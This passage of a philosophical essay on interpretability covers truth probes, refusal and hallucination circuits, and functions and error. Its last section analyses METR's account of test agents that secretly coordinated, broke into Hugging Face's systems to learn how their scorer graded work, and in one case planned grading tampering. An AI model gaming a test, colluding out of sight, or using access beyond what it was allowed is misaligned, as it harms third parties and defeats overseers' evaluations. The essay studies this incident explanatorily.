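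An autoencoder can thus rebuild activations quite well from parts that the model doesn't have. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also warns that we have no good reason to expect the units and weights inside a deep network to stand for things we can name, even if its inputs and outputs have a clear interpretation. In a simple statistical model that predicts body weight from height, by contrast, nearly every variable stands for something we can name. Duede also holds that nobody can identify the high-level rules by which deep networks transform their inputs. That claim is too strong now that researchers have worked out how small networks add. But the warning about single units and features still applies, since a good score for a name does not show that we have divided the network into the right parts.

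### A direction for "true"

Of all the names researchers give to parts of a model, "true" matters most here, because it would seem to put a semantic word inside the mechanism. A truth direction, as *Truth Neurons* (2025) explains, is a direction in some layer's activations along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark found one by training linear probes on a model's activations for plain factual statements, some true and some false. One simple way to get such a direction is

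d = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

The score of a new statement with activation x is then d · x, and a high score counts as "true".

According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), changing activations along directions that separate true statements from false ones makes models more likely to complete a text truthfully. These directions therefore have a causal role, but other properties might fit their causes and effects as well as truth does. For example, people assert true statements more often than false ones, and true statements may be more likely continuations of a text. In a badly chosen set of examples, true statements may also be affirmative more often.

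Negation can tell some of these properties apart:

| Statement | True | Affirmative in form | Names a place and the state usually given for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Texas | yes | yes | yes |
| Dallas is in Ohio | no | yes | no |
| Dallas is not in Texas | no | no | yes |
| Dallas is not in Ohio | yes | no | no |

If researchers train a probe only on statements like the first two, it may just learn which names usually go together. If so, it will misclassify both negated statements. A probe for affirmative form would classify two of the four correctly, which is no better than guessing.

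A linear probe needs more than these two properties to separate the true statements from the false ones. Write *a* = 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated, and *b* = 1 for a usual pair and −1 for an unusual one. A statement is true exactly when *ab* = 1. A weighted sum *ua* + *vb* + *c* would have to be positive for the two true statements and negative for the two false ones. Adding the sums for the true statements gives 2*c* > 0, while adding the sums for the false ones gives 2*c* < 0, and these can't both hold. So if a linear probe gets all four right, the model must already have combined the two properties in some way before the layer where the probe reads its activations.

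*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports, citing Marks and Tegmark, that the directions for truth can shift when statements contain a negation. A direction fitted to affirmative statements may therefore depend partly on which words occur together. This counts against labeling it "true" without qualification, though the model may still have a more general direction.

The same paper tests another rival explanation, based on style. Encyclopedias contain more true statements than casual posts do, so a model might separate true statements from false ones by their vocabulary. The paper found that models also acquire a truth direction that does not depend on vocabulary, though it takes longer to emerge in training. But the paper describes this kind of truth as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data", which for a simple fact is close to being commonly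 asserted.

What people commonly assert differs from what is true when many of them are wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used false statements that people in some past era accepted. For example, medieval astronomers would have accepted that the sun goes round the earth, but not that it goes round the moon. A probe that separated the falsehoods an era accepted from those it did not was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. If the truth probe had picked up only what the era accepted, the two should have pointed in similar directions.

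This evidence is useful but limited. Perpendicular probes can still give related scores if a model's activations vary mostly along a direction between them. Most modern texts may also reject a claim that people accepted centuries ago, so the test doesn't show whether the probe follows the majority of the training data. According to the paper, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. Separating likelihood from truth would require many true statements that hardly anyone writes, such as "Dallas is not in Ohio", and false ones that people write often.

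Another problem with a probe that has only two answers is that it must give one of them to every statement, even "The city of Quorvath is in Sweden", where I made up the city. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds statements that are neither true nor false to the data. It reports that common linear classifiers do not find reliable directions for truth, and proposes a method with three answers instead.

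Its definition of "true" also shows how far the word can move from its ordinary sense. If K is what a model has absorbed from training, a statement φ counts as true when

P(φ | K) ≥ ζ

for some threshold ζ, and as false when its negation has enough support. By this definition, a widespread error could count as true for a model trained on texts that repeat it. This may be the right quantity for predicting the model's outputs. But whether a statement has it depends on the model's training, while the ordinary truth of "Dallas is in Texas" depends on Texas.

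### Sorting the statements first

Harding describes a probe's training data as including the true label for each input, so someone had to know which statements were true before any of these probes could exist. The explanation therefore seems to rely on truth from the start.

However, the calculation uses only the labels 1 and 0. Suppose that sorting statements about cities by whether they match a particular atlas gives every statement the same label as sorting them by truth. Neither average in the formula for d changes, so we get the same direction, and we could have called it "agrees with the atlas" instead. The labels help us choose a direction, but we can't use them to choose between names that agree on every example.

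Medicine has similar cases. To find a chemical marker for a disease, doctors compare blood from people with and without it. The diagnoses guide the search, but the chemical's causes and effects do not depend on what the doctors know. The chemical might turn out to mark inflammation in general, and doctors would learn this by testing patients with other illnesses, not by rechecking how they sorted the first group.

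Researchers could also look, without the labels, for a direction that gives every statement and its negation opposite scores. This would not settle what to call the direction either, because a direction that tracks what a certain newspaper would print would also tend to score a statement and its negation oppositely.

So the sorting uses truth only in the method. The way the probes generalise is a better argument for using truth in the explanation. The role-playing paper reports that its truth probes work well on other sets of statements. If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on sums and translations, we will want to know what "Dallas is in Texas" has in common with "Seven is less than nine", since they share hardly any words. "They are both true" is a short answer, and we can use it to choose where to try the probe next.

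For simple statements, a causal account can offer another answer. Suppose a statement has a subject s, a relation r and a final word o, and let N(s, r, o) be the number of times the training text combines them. The probe might give a high score when o is the word with the largest N(s, r, o) for that s and r, a rule we can state without calling anything true. Computing this could improve a model's predictions if texts with one unusual claim tend to contain more, because the model could then give a higher probability to another unusual claim after the first.

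The two answers make the same predictions wherever most writers are right, but different predictions about common misconceptions. If a probe's output matched the facts where most of the training text is wrong, perhaps because the model had combined many other statements that imply the right answer, "true" would help us predict that output and the rule about counts would not. If the output matched the majority view, "true" would be a gloss in Egan's sense, and it would be misleading in exactly these cases.

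Even a probe that followed the facts would not explain every false output. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* mentions evidence that a model's predictions can conflict with what its truth direction indicates. To explain such an output, we must find what other parts of the model contributed, and calling the direction "true" doesn't help with that.

### Quantities without a word

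A feature can lack a name because nobody has labelled it or because we have no word for it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly counts features without human labels among the signs that language models have a rich internal organisation, and mentions features for concepts that nobody had labelled during training. But we may already have a word for something that nobody labelled, so a feature is stronger evidence of that organisation if we look for a word for it and can't find one.

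Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take names from the model's own vocabulary. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculate how a small change to an activation h would change the final vectors at that position and later ones. They average the result over positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The scores

W_U · norm(J h)

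then rank all the tokens by how strongly h would, on average, dispose the model to produce them now or later. Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U turns it into scores for tokens. The readout is a list of the top tokens.

This method names a direction "spider" because it tends to raise the score of the token "spider", not because a second model guessed what some passages have in common. The name therefore mentions a word and implies nothing about animals, yet we can use it to predict more than the token's score. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. We could predict this from knowing how many legs ants have, but not from the definition of the readout alone. Across 50 prompts that required such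 an intermediate step, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

Most of the model's activity has no such name. Rebuilding activations from a small number of these directions never captured more than 10% of their variation. Most features from sparse autoencoders also lay outside the part these directions could rebuild, and many of those features concerned syntax and other bookkeeping. Some of this may reflect the method, which can only use single tokens as names. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked poorly for small numbers, and they could not tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or in directions that don't match the number words.

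A name can appear in the readout without explaining the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". This changed the model's answer to French when they asked which language the passage was in, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often in every case. If someone drew a circuit for the continuation and labeled part of it "Spanish" because the word was in the readout, they would be naming a part that made no difference to the continuation.

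In a different task, the model did use a quantity that was missing from the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it text with line breaks at a regular width, it continued the text at about the same width, so it must have had some measure of line length. Hardly any number words appeared in the readout, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, number words did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

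Some of a language model's activations vary with the number of characters since the last line break, a quantity we can describe with a phrase but not with a single word. It is less clear how many features we would be naming with that phrase. Researchers have described these activations both as a family of separate features, each active over a certain range, and as positions along one curve. We would have several things to name under the first description and only one under the second. Either way, the count grows with each token by that token's length, and a line break becomes more likely as the count approaches the width of the earlier lines. This account refers only to the text, and we can use it to predict where the next break will come without deciding what to call the features.

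## Inventing facts about unfamiliar people

We can explain why a model starts a new line without deciding whether the line break is correct. False answers seem different, because we single them out for explanation only after judging them false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. If explaining any output requires the word "error", explaining a hallucination should.

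### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with the name of a sport, so some sport was a good prediction, although nothing indicated which one. When the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in a conversation, the output was an apology and a statement that the model could find no definitive record of him.

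They traced the start of the apology back through the model's features, as they had done for the Dallas prompt. Features for sports raise the scores of various sports, but a group labelled "can't answer" raises the score of the apology more. This group receives input from features that are active in almost any conversation, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active.

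When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate other features, labelled "known entity" and "known answer", which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Roughly, the strength of that group is

C = [d + u − wk]₊,

where *d* is the input it receives in any conversation, *u* the input from the features for unfamiliar names, *k* the strength of the "known" features and *w* a positive weight. The model refuses if C is large enough to outweigh the scores of the possible answers.

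The model can output an invented answer when *k* is high, even if it has no specific answer to give. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the "known answer" features were inactive and the model apologised.

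Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes answers with words like "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate features for unfamiliar names | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
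| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known" features | Eventually refuses |

The third result differs from what the account predicts. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Similar features in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and compared the answers with Wikidata, a public database. They counted a person or thing as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they then calculated

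(share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

Some features in the middle layers had a strongly positive or negative score for all four kinds of name. One responded to unknown names, including the made-up film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

When Ferrando and colleagues amplified this feature, the smaller model's chat version refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the feature also made certain attention heads attend less to the name of the person or thing in the prompt. These heads normally carry information about that person or thing from the name to the end of the prompt.

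Ferrando and colleagues needed a standard of correctness to sort names into known and unknown, much as researchers need true and false statements to find a truth direction. But the features themselves seem to depend on familiarity. When the team tested 283 titles of real songs released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown names were more active and features for known names were less active. We can describe this dependence in terms of which names the training text contained, without calling any answer right or wrong.

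### True and false answers from the same causes

None of the quantities in C depends on whether the answer is true. As with the twin models' answer "Austin", the same calculation could have produced a true answer, for instance if Karpathy had secretly helped write the ImageNet paper.

It is tempting to reply that the Jordan and Karpathy answers have different causes. The training text links Jordan to basketball very often, while Karpathy's name probably led to the paper only through a general association with deep learning. This is a real difference between recalling and guessing, but it doesn't coincide with the difference between true and false:

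| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The training text often links the name to the answer | Michael Jordan plays basketball | Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake" |
| The model supplies something typical | A random sport that Batkin happens to play | Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper |

Many people have repeated the story about Marie Antoinette, though historians doubt it. If a model repeats it too, the process may be the same as for Jordan. The mechanism explains which row of the table an answer belongs in, but the column depends on whether the answer is true, and we have to look up the facts to find that out.

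A model's activity can still help predict errors. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active in texts about unknown or undisclosed information. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, we can use the feature's activity to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. This works because guesses are wrong more often than recalled facts are. Even perfect prediction would show only that the feature correlates with errors, not that it makes an answer wrong.

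### An adder that drops a digit

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a more general reason why causes do not settle what counts as an error. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", rather than another function that gives the same results for every sum the person has done so far. One proposal is that the person is disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If they meant whatever function matched their dispositions, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be following a different rule correctly instead of making mistakes. A person's dispositions therefore do not determine how the person should answer.

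A device that adds two-digit numbers but has no place for a hundreds digit correctly gives 73 for 41 + 32, but it gives 23 for 75 + 48, when the sum is 123. We can say that it adds and fails whenever the sum reaches 100, or that it adds modulo 100 and never fails. The wiring is the same under both descriptions. For the pair task, we could treat departures from a simpler model as errors, but here the rule without errors is about as simple as the rule with them.

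We have to know what the device should do before we can say what working properly means, so it doesn't help to say that it would answer 123 if it worked properly. Kripke similarly argues that whether any machine has malfunctioned depends on its designer's intentions. A designer who wanted the gears to slip would think the machine was working perfectly when they did.

Claude's refusal circuit also fits two descriptions:

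1. It lets an answer through when the model can give a correct one. For Karpathy, it failed.
2. It lets an answer through when the name is familiar. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it worked.

Both explanations fit the results of the interventions, and the second probably makes better predictions about well-known people with little-known publications. When we say the "known" features misfired, we assume the first explanation.

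If we take the meaning of the English words for granted, the model's answer is false, since publication records show that Karpathy didn't write the paper. But we can't tell from this whether any part of the model malfunctioned, because a network may produce a falsehood even when every part does what it was supposed to do.

### What training selected

One way to work out what a part is supposed to do is to ask why it is there. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of certain nerve cells in V1, a brain region that processes vision. Their function is to detect edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that is active when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. On some theories the paper discusses, learning can give a state its function without natural selection, so training might do the same for the states of a language model.

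The standard then depends on what training rewarded. Williams argues that pre-training rewards probable text and does not penalize the most likely continuation of a sentence if it is false. But human raters can reject an answer *because* it is false, and fine-tuning on their ratings then changes the weights for that reason. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would meet the standard of pre-training, since most people would still write "Warsaw", but not the standard of fine-tuning for truth.

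By the first standard, "Pickleball" is hardly an error either. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the best a pre-trained model can do is give each sport a probability that matches how often such sentences end with it. A model that did this perfectly would still often name a sport Batkin does not play.

Fine-tuning may therefore matter a great deal to this approach. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives it an important role in connecting a model's states to the world. However, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models could make this connection in limited domains without human feedback.

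Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether truth is a standard for a model's internal states as well as its answers. They hold that truth is a standard for beliefs in particular. Someone who falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, but merely imagining it is not defective. In their view, a pre-trained model's states serve to predict text, so being false does not make them defective. This applies even if the model has an internal picture of the world, because a simpler but inaccurate picture might predict the text better. Truth could become a standard for these states, which would make them beliefs, if developers fine-tuned the model for truthfulness, deliberately chose true texts for training, or connected the model to a camera.

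Hofweber and colleagues mention the objection to their view that raters reward what they believe to be true. Comparing fine-tuning with the frog's case makes this more worrying. Frogs that snapped at small dark things survived because the things were usually food, which kept them alive whatever its colour. Williams concludes that frogs succeed only when they catch food. In fine-tuning, however, the raters' approval changes the weights, and truth has an effect only by influencing what they approve. If a disposition's function is whatever directly kept it in place, a fine-tuned model's function is to produce answers that raters accept. Williams can reply that truth is still among the causes, which is more convincing when raters look up the answers than when they rely on memory.

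Ferrando and colleagues found their features in models that had only been pre-trained, then showed that the same features affected refusals in the chat versions. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Before fine-tuning, the features may have helped predict text about familiar names, which only required them to detect familiarity. Which of Claude's two descriptions is right may therefore depend on which stage of training we count. Biologists have a similar problem with feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any of them could fly.

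A wrong answer also need not involve a part that failed at its selected function. Selection can preserve a hawk's way of hunting even if most of its attacks fail. Similarly, if training rewards lucky guesses and does not penalise unlucky ones, the disposition to guess will persist. An unlucky guess then fails even though the disposition behind it is working as training shaped it.

### What people use the system for

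*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes looking at how people use a system instead of how it arose. Under this proposal, a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system has one if it contributes to the function of the whole. So if people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if developers trained it only to predict text.

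A part can have such a function without anyone understanding it. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The builders couldn't have known this, but they wanted durable concrete, so, according to the abstract, forming these plates was the minerals' function.

The account resembles Cummins's, except that a deployed system is supposed to do something. A part that doesn't make its usual contribution is therefore malfunctioning, not just playing a different causal role. According to the abstract, deployment functions also suit researchers better than selected functions, because researchers usually care more about how a model will fail at its present task than about what training once rewarded.

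This last point is persuasive. If a random process happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights as Claude, the file would have no training history, so nothing in it would have a selected function. But if a company used it to answer questions, we would have the same reasons to find out why it attributes papers to the wrong people, and the same interventions would work. However, only the training history can explain why Claude came to have a refusal circuit.

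However, knowing what the whole system is for doesn't always tell us what a part is for. The "known" features in the refusal circuit might help the system answer factual questions by detecting when an answer is available, or by detecting familiar names, which usually come with answers. Under the second description, the features performed their function in the Karpathy case, even though the system as a whole failed. Similarly, if a block of Roman concrete cracked even though its mineral plates had formed as usual, we wouldn't attribute the crack to the minerals.

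People can also use the same model for different purposes. A novelist who asks for a minor character's biography may be happy to read that Michael Batkin plays pickleball, but a journalist who gets the same sentence may have to publish a correction. The same internal state would misrepresent in one conversation but not in the other. This will seem strange to someone who thinks content should help explain what a state does, since the state is the same in both. It is less strange if content is a gloss, which can vary with people's purposes.

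Another possibility is that users' assessments themselves set the standard. Kripke gives a similar response to his own puzzle. He suggests that we are entitled to say someone means addition when their answers agree often enough with the community's. For a model, an error might then be an answer that users reject.

But users can accept an answer that is wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that included invented cases, which they had believed were real. The answers were errors because the cases were not in court records, not because users would have rejected them after checking those records. Users do decide whether they want a real case or a fictional one.

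### Valid and invalid answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also rely on dividing right answers from wrong ones in their mathematical explanation of hallucination, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then assume that all the training text is valid and ask how often a pre-trained model will still produce an error.

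They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test it on an equal mixture of training text and errors picked at random. If *e* is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong, then

P(model produces an error) ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of training text the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output it accepts.

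We can prove this as follows. Suppose the classifier accepts a share *s* of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least *s*. If the classifier also rejects a share *m* of the training text, it rejects at least *m* − δ of the model's output. Rejected valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest of the rejected output must be errors. Since *s* + *m* = 2*e*, the accepted and rejected errors together make up at least 2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ of the model's output.

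If a question asks for someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the answers will be errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that we can predict the error rate for facts that follow no pattern by counting how often those facts appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear in it only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

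The proof doesn't rely on the valid texts being true. Kalai and colleagues describe E as "an arbitrary subset" of the plausible texts, and Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asks listeners to think of outputs as already labelled. Suppose every text in the training data gave each birthday one day late. We could put the late dates in V and all the others, including the true ones, in E. The same bound would then apply to how often the model gives a date other than the late one, and a true date would count as an error.

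The explanation still needs the division, because without it there would be no rate to explain, and the bound depends on how hard the division is to learn. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can separate well-spelled text from misspelled text, and models seldom misspell words. No pattern connects most people's names with their birthdays, so models often get birthdays wrong. The explanation of this real difference would work equally well if we called the two sets "left" and "right".

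The word "error" covers wrong answers with different kinds of causes. A model may invent a birthday because its training text never mentioned the date, or repeat a misconception that appeared in the text often. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". This may be partly because the model receives whole tokens instead of letters, since a related model that first spelled out the word counted one D.

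Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations are avoidable, since a system could look up a fixed list of questions in a database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucinations persist after fine-tuning largely because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

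They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and subtracting points for mistakes. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 9 points when *t* is 0.9. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

People's judgements about which answers are correct are among the causes here. If developers adjust a model to raise its scores against an answer key, those scores affect the weights. If the key lists the wrong birthday for someone, giving that date raises the model's score and giving the right one lowers it. To explain what the model learned, we therefore need to know what the key contained. The person's actual birthday matters only if it affected what someone wrote in the key.

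## Explaining what an agent does by its beliefs and reasons

How developers score a model can affect what it does during a test as well as what it learns in training. In July 2026, OpenAI was using cybersecurity tasks to test agents, which are language models that take actions, such as running commands, over many steps. Some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains the break-in mainly by the agents' attempt to find out how an automated scorer would grade their work. It does not explain the break-in in terms of circuits or features.

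### The evidence for a motive

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in the break-in. According to METR, they were looking for a general way to pass tasks they could not solve. They had already worked out which answers the scorer counted as correct, but they expected it to check the record of their work too and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

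We therefore have to explain the break-in by the agents' false expectation about the scorer, rather than by how the scorer actually worked. A causal account can include this expectation without treating it as a state that is about the scorer. METR traces it to a paper about the test that the agents had read, so we can say that this text led to an internal state, or to a passage of written reasoning, which then led to the search. The fact that the expectation was false still seems like a strong argument for talk of beliefs, since only a state that is about the scorer can be wrong about it. But calling it false adds that OpenAI's scorer worked differently, which explains why the search was unnecessary and not why it happened.

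METR's evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning text the models wrote between actions. METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several labels. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 as helping other agents. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

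These numbers are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it notes that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was assessing. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the others ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not rerun that model under different conditions.

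Such a rerun could distinguish the motives. Suppose we gave some of the agents an accurate description of the scorer that made clear a correct answer was enough to pass. They should then submit the answers they have if they had mainly wanted to know how to get past the scorer, and keep looking if they had mainly wanted genuine solutions. This experiment would change only the input text, and we could describe its result without the word "belief".

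### What a circuit would explain

A circuit-level account of the break-in would be enormous, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and a graph like the one for the Dallas prompt covers only a single output. Its size would make it hard to produce, but does not imply that it would leave anything out.

The stronger reason to keep the motive is that, to explain why so many agents joined in, we need to say what hundreds of runs had in common. The agents had different tasks, had read different messages and ran on two different models, so the same features need not have been active in all of them. "They were looking for information about the scorer" describes a similarity between the runs. It also leads us to expect that interest would fade if the break-in turned up nothing about the scorer. Activity did drop sharply the next day, and METR thinks the lack of useful results contributed.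 But many runs ended at the same time for unknown reasons, so the drop is weak support for this explanation.

Reasoning text of one kind makes commands of another kind more likely, because the text becomes part of the model's input. We could try to state the similarity in these causal terms. But someone would still have to decide which passages are of the same kind, and the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that differed from one task to the next. In practice, people or other language models sort the passages by what they are about, much as people had to sort the photographs of faces for the pair task.

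The motive doesn't explain why these models would go to such lengths for a passing score when most people would stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR proposal to treat the origins of misbehaviour in training separately from how an agent's reasoning developed. METR's own report left training out. If researchers found an internal state that makes agents disregard the limits of a task, and could trace it to particular training runs, they would learn something that no summary of the agents' motives contains. Finding such a circuit would add to METR's explanation without replacing it.

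### The intentional stance

METR's explanation is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code.

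*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives a deliberately simple version of Dennett's view, on which having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour we can fruitfully explain by beliefs. Dennett thought such explanations pick out "real patterns" in the world, which we would miss if we described only the parts, so he denied that beliefs are a useful fiction. The similarity between the 700 runs would be such a pattern.

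However, a system's choices may fit more than one set of beliefs and desires. One agent had prepared to tamper with the grading of its own answer, then dropped the plan minutes before submitting. Its written reasoning put the chance that tampering would help at less than 5%, and the chance that it would spoil the task at perhaps more than 20%. If we take these limits as the probabilities and count the gain and the loss as equally large, the expected value of tampering is

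0.05 × 1 − 0.20 × 1 = −0.15.

An agent that put both chances at 10%, but cared half as much about the gain and twice as much about the loss, would get

0.10 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 2 = −0.15.

Both agents would drop the plan. This is a general problem. If P(s) is the probability an agent gives to a state of affairs *s*, and U(a, s) is the value it places on doing *a* in that state, the expected value of *a* is

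EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) U(a, s).

For any other probabilities P′ that are positive wherever P is, we can set U′(a, s) = U(a, s) P(s)/P′(s), and every action keeps its expected value. As with the network that could be adding or multiplying, we can't tell the two descriptions apart from the agent's choices unless we assume something more about what it wants. The percentages in the agent's text support the first description only if the text reflects what drove the choice.

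### Reading beliefs off internal states

We could also look for the beliefs inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to recover a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He starts from a puzzle David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a version that allowed only facts about behaviour, and Chalmers places Dennett in the same tradition. For a language model, Chalmers would start from its weights, activations, training history and relevant facts about its surroundings.

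The result would be a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A list of active features is not enough to produce such a log. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a feature for the scorer might be active whether an agent judges that the scorer will read its record, supposes so to see what would follow, or wants the scorer to read it.

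Current methods are of limited use for explaining what a model does by its beliefs and reasons. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers describes, trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name went with which country. They could then read off statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the method works only for kinds of statement that researchers have prepared for in advance, and most of the methods Chalmers reviews deal with states that resemble beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs by labelling statements as true or false, as they did to find truth directions, but to train one for goals they would already need to know what the system's goals are.

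Chalmers notes that theories of content usually rely on evidence about what information a state carries and what the system does with it. Such evidence could help explain why the agent gave up its plan to tamper. If, across many tasks, some internal state rose and fell with the actual risk of spoiling the task, researchers could use it to estimate the agent's probabilities. They could then work out from its choices how much it cared about failing, which the choices alone leave open.

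The proposal doesn't require models to have minds. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. A critic of semantic words could accept this kind of goal, since we can describe the thermostat completely by saying that the heating stays on until a metal strip bends far enough.

### Starting from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that probes and circuits may be too narrow to show which attitude a system has, such as whether it believes something or only accepts it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. This acceptance guides what the lawyer does, comes up in many contexts and has to fit with other things the lawyer accepts. It would therefore meet most of the conditions for belief that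 Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed for language models. Friedman and Duede report these conditions as accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use in producing outputs.

A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out whether the agents believed that the scorer would read their records or only accepted it to be safe, we would have to vary the evidence for the check and the consequences of failing it separately. If the evidence stayed the same but the agents took the risk whenever the consequences were minor, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on labelled statements could distinguish the two.

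They compare the situation to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists. Another of their examples is a species of fish that finds objects in the dark with an electric field. Experimenters had been applying electrical signals across the whole fish, but when researchers watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. Using narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

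Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training and standing instructions, its prompt, its available tools and the earlier conversation. The Hugging Face case partly supports this approach. Much of what METR describes, such as agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, could appear only once the agents had a way to communicate, so tests of single agents would not have revealed it.

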